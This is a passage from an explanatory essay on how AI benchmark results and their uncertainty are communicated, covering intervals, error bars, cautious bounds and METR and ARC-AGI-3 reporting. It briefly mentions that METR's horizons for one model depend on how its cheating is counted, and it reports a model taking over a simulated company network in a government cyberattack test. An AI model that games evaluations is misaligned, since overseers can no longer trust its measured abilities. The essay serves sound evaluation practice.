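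But in that second study, the range didn't make the number seem less certain either, so some readers may have ignored it. Van der Bles and colleagues found that halving or doubling the width of a range made no significant difference to how uncertain the number seemed. Evaluators can therefore publish ranges with little risk of losing trust, but they can't expect readers to know whether a range is wide. A comparison would help, for example that a lead of less than 9 points on a 100-task test could easily be due to chance.

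Readers also differ in ways these averages don't show. According to a review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25% to 49% of participants in earlier studies saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

### Mistaking a precise average for a predictable outcome

Readers who notice an interval may still misunderstand it. In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) asked people to imagine a contest in which the player who slides a boulder farther wins 250 "Ice Dollars". Players could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, compared with 100 for the standard one. The standard deviation of a single slide was about 15 metres, so the special boulder would beat the standard one only 57% of the time.

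One group saw a chart with 95% confidence intervals for the average distance each boulder slid. These were based on 1,000 slides of each boulder, so they extended about a metre either way and were far apart. Another group saw 95% prediction intervals, which show where single slides land. These extended 30 metres either way and overlapped almost completely. The first group put the chance of winning at 86% on average and would pay 80 Ice Dollars to rent the special boulder. The second group put the chance at 67% and would pay 50. Both groups overestimated the benefit, since renting the boulder was worth only 17.5 Ice Dollars to someone maximising expected winnings.

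Explaining both kinds of interval in the caption narrowed the gap in what people would pay, but only from 30 to 18 Ice Dollars. In a second experiment, Hofman and colleagues found that an animation showing one random slide of each boulder at a time worked about as well as the prediction intervals. Zhang, Heck and colleagues found in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* that experts make the same mistake.

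Readers can make the same error with AI scores. Suppose one model passes 70% of 10,000 tasks and another passes 74%. Each score has a margin of error of about ±0.9 points, so a chart would show two short error bars with a clear gap between them. But if the models' successes are independent, there is a 22% chance that only the better model succeeds on a new task and an 18% chance that only the other does. In the remaining 60% of cases, both succeed or both fail, so the choice of model makes no difference. The averages are useful to a company that plans to run a million tasks, but someone with a single task would learn more from the 22% and 18% figures.

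### Error bars, shading and tiers

Many charts don't make clear which interval they show. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo observes that AI companies usually leave out error bars, and that the bars they do print nearly always extend one standard error either way. Such a bar has about 68% coverage, and a 95% interval is about twice as wide. For 70 passes in 100 tasks, the one-standard-error bar runs from 65% to 75% and the 95% interval from 61% to 79%. Labels are often missing or vague. In one label, Anthropic explains that the bars come from "bootstrap sampling within problems", so readers have to guess whether they show standard errors or confidence intervals.

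Arawjo worries mainly that readers treat two error bars that don't overlap as proof of a difference. How misleading this is depends on whether the models were tested on the same tasks. The table gives the p-value when two equally long bars just touch, first for independent errors and then for errors with a correlation of 0.5, which is typical of models tested on the same tasks.

| Bars that just touch | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
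|---|---|---|
| One standard error | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 95% interval | 0.006 | 0.0001 |

For models tested on the same tasks, checking whether their standard-error bars overlap gives about the right answer on whether the models differ, but only by coincidence. Checking whether their 95% intervals overlap is far too strict a test. Arawjo's advice to use labelled 95% intervals is still sound for reading a single score. A chart comparing models should show the difference between their scores, with an interval for that difference.

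A bar with sharp ends also encourages readers to treat values just inside it as possible and values just outside as impossible. Arawjo therefore proposes graded shading, adapted from a 2014 study by Correll and Gleicher in which fading bars helped people draw better conclusions. The 95% interval is solid, and the colour fades to 20% opacity at the ends of the 99% interval and 2% at the ends of the 99.9% interval. For 70 passes in 100, the solid part would run from 61% to 79%, and the faintest part would end near 55% and 85%. Readers can then see that 80% is only slightly less plausible than 79%.

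Tiers, the alternative to exact ranks described earlier, have sharp edges too, and they don't show how large the differences between models are.

An evaluator can keep the central estimate on a chart, although some designers would remove it so that readers look at the uncertainty. Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020), in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, tested four kinds of chart with and without a marker for the mean, and found that adding the mean biased readers' judgements only slightly.

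### A cautious bound beside the best estimate

Another format puts a best estimate and a cautious limit in the same sentence. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) adapts a detective board game into a reasoning test with 37 questions about 11 cases. GPT-5 scored 2.10 out of 3, while five computer science students averaged 1.43. Leelawat and Griffin estimate that GPT-5 is at the 98th percentile of human performance, and are 95% confident that it is at the 86th or higher.

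The sentence is easy to understand and makes clear that the 98 is uncertain. The 86 is the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval (86 to 100), so under the method's assumptions the confidence that the true percentile is above 86 is nearer 97.5%. That error is small and conservative. A bigger problem is that the percentiles describe a bell curve fitted to five people. If we keep the bell curve but account for the uncertainty in its centre and width, the chance that another such student would score below GPT-5 is about 92%. Without the bell curve, we know only that GPT-5 outscored all five students. A model that outscores only 55% of students would do that one time in 20, so the 95% lower bound would be the 55th percentile.

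Which end of the interval is the cautious one to report also depends on the claim. For GPT-4.1, the best estimate was the 53rd percentile and the interval ran from 0 to 91. Leelawat and Griffin write that they are 95% confident the model is at the 91st percentile or lower. This guards against overrating GPT-4.1, but it hides how little information the test gives about where the model stands. Giving both ends would be better when the interval is that wide.

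Many readers read only the abstract, which reports that models reached "approximately the top 5%" but doesn't mention the cautious bound of 86. A cautious bound protects readers only if it is given every time the estimate is.

### Two headline numbers

METR's time-horizon results can reach the public without their uncertainty. METR publishes a 95% interval for every model, but Arawjo notes that the bars on the chart are almost too faint to see and that the figures appear when a reader hovers over a point. Screenshots omit the hover text, and *Against the METR graph*, by Witkin, describes how widely screenshots of the chart have spread on social media. METR's own summary also left out the success rate, describing the measure as "the length of tasks AI agents can complete" without mentioning that the agents fail half the time at that length. Faisal's headline, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth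 of Human Work*, leaves out both the interval and the success rate. These are only examples, and there seems to be no systematic count of how often the press omits METR's intervals.

Witkin also objects that the intervals leave out errors in the human times. ErnestScribbler found that random errors would widen the intervals only slightly, but Witkin's point about who was timed is stronger. On some tasks from METR's own code, the engineers who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster than the people METR hired for timing. Journalists can convey this difference, which an interval can't show, by writing "tasks that take a hired contractor five hours" instead of "five-hour tasks".

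GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are an even clearer case. In this test, a system must work out unfamiliar interactive environments. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for Astra on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models from different developers. It scored 99.9% on a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the text it can consider at one time. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test. The technology news site The Next Web ran the headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

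An error bar around either score would describe the variation between repeated runs with that harness, and more runs wouldn't close the gap between the two scores. Their average, 81.3%, wouldn't describe performance with either harness. The 62.7% is the right number for comparing Astra with other developers' models, and the 99.9% shows what it can do with tools built for it. The Next Web's headline corrects OpenAI's claim but overstates the harness's role, because a harness can't solve anything without a capable model. One sentence could report both results: "Astra scored 62.7% with the standard tools and 99.9% with tools that OpenAI designed."

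### Manski's case against unwarranted certainty

The economist Charles Manski has long criticised the habit of reporting a single number for an uncertain quantity. In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), he argues that analysts can always get a more precise answer by making stronger assumptions, but each one makes the answer less credible. One of his examples is the official estimate that the US health care law of 2010 would reduce the federal deficit by $138 billion over ten years, a single number that depended on how employers, patients and future politicians would behave. Manski prefers a range that covers the defensible assumptions. A government that knows how uncertain a forecast is can hedge, for example by trying several policies and expanding the one that works.

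Manski's ranges come from varying the assumptions that are held fixed when computing a confidence interval. METR's three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, which depend on how one counts cheating, and Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 are consistent with his advice. A chart showing only one of those numbers would not be, even if its error bars were perfect.

The trust experiments suggest that the public, at least, tolerates ranges well. The usual objection to reporting ranges is that busy people want one number. Manski repeats a story in which President Lyndon Johnson supposedly said that ranges are for cattle when an economist gave him an uncertain forecast.

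A more serious worry is that readers will choose whichever end of a range suits them. *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies in which people's motives and worldviews affected which values in a range they thought likely, even after accounting for their skill with numbers. Van der Bles and colleagues found that attitudes to immigration did not change how people reacted to a range around a migration figure. The two findings are compatible, because people can trust a range equally and still disagree about which values in it are likely.

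The effect was weaker when Dieckmann and colleagues made the correct interpretation clear. When the uncertainty follows a bell curve, a report could explain that a value at either end of a 95% interval is about a seventh as plausible as the central estimate.

Wide intervals may also make a warning easier to dismiss. Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated network attack in six of ten attempts, which gives an interval from 31% to 83%, and a sceptic could reply that the true rate may be only 31%. The best answer is to calculate the risk at that rate. An attacker with five independent attempts would still succeed at least once 84% of the time, so the warning holds across the whole interval. If a warning holds only at the upper end, readers should know that too.

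Giving a range may protect the people who issue warnings. In *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts* (Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic, 2010), participants read mock forecasts and judged the forecasters in hindsight. They tended to blame forecasters less, and find them more credible, when the forecast had been a range.

### One result for three readers

Batalis suggests asking two questions about any evaluation: what did it measure, and what claims does that support? The answers are the same for every audience, but the useful level of detail is not. AISI's result could appear in three versions. The first is for a specialist:

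> Claude Mythos Preview (newer checkpoint) completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts (60%, 95% Wilson interval 31–83%). GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10 (30%, 11–60%). The difference is 30 percentage points (95% Newcombe interval −12 to +60; Fisher's exact test, p = 0.37). The intervals cover variation between attempts on this one network. We attach the number of steps completed in each attempt.

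A regulator has to decide something, so the second version includes a planning figure and the value judgement behind it:

> Claude Mythos Preview can take over a small, undefended simulated company network, which we estimate would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. We recommend planning for a success rate of 76% on this network, because we treat underestimating the rate as nine times as bad as overestimating it. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, but this difference is too little evidence to regulate the two models differently. We did not test either model on a defended network in this evaluation.

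The third is for a newspaper:

> An AI model took over a simulated company network in six out of ten attempts in a UK government test. With more attempts, its success rate could turn out to be anywhere from about three in ten to eight in ten. A rival model succeeded three times out of ten, but the test was too small to show which is better. The network had no defenders, so a real company could be much harder to attack.

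The newspaper version leaves out the names of the statistical methods but keeps the range, because a vague remark that the result is uncertain would probably reduce trust more and give readers less information. It also keeps the counts, so a specialist who sees only the newspaper can calculate both models' intervals.
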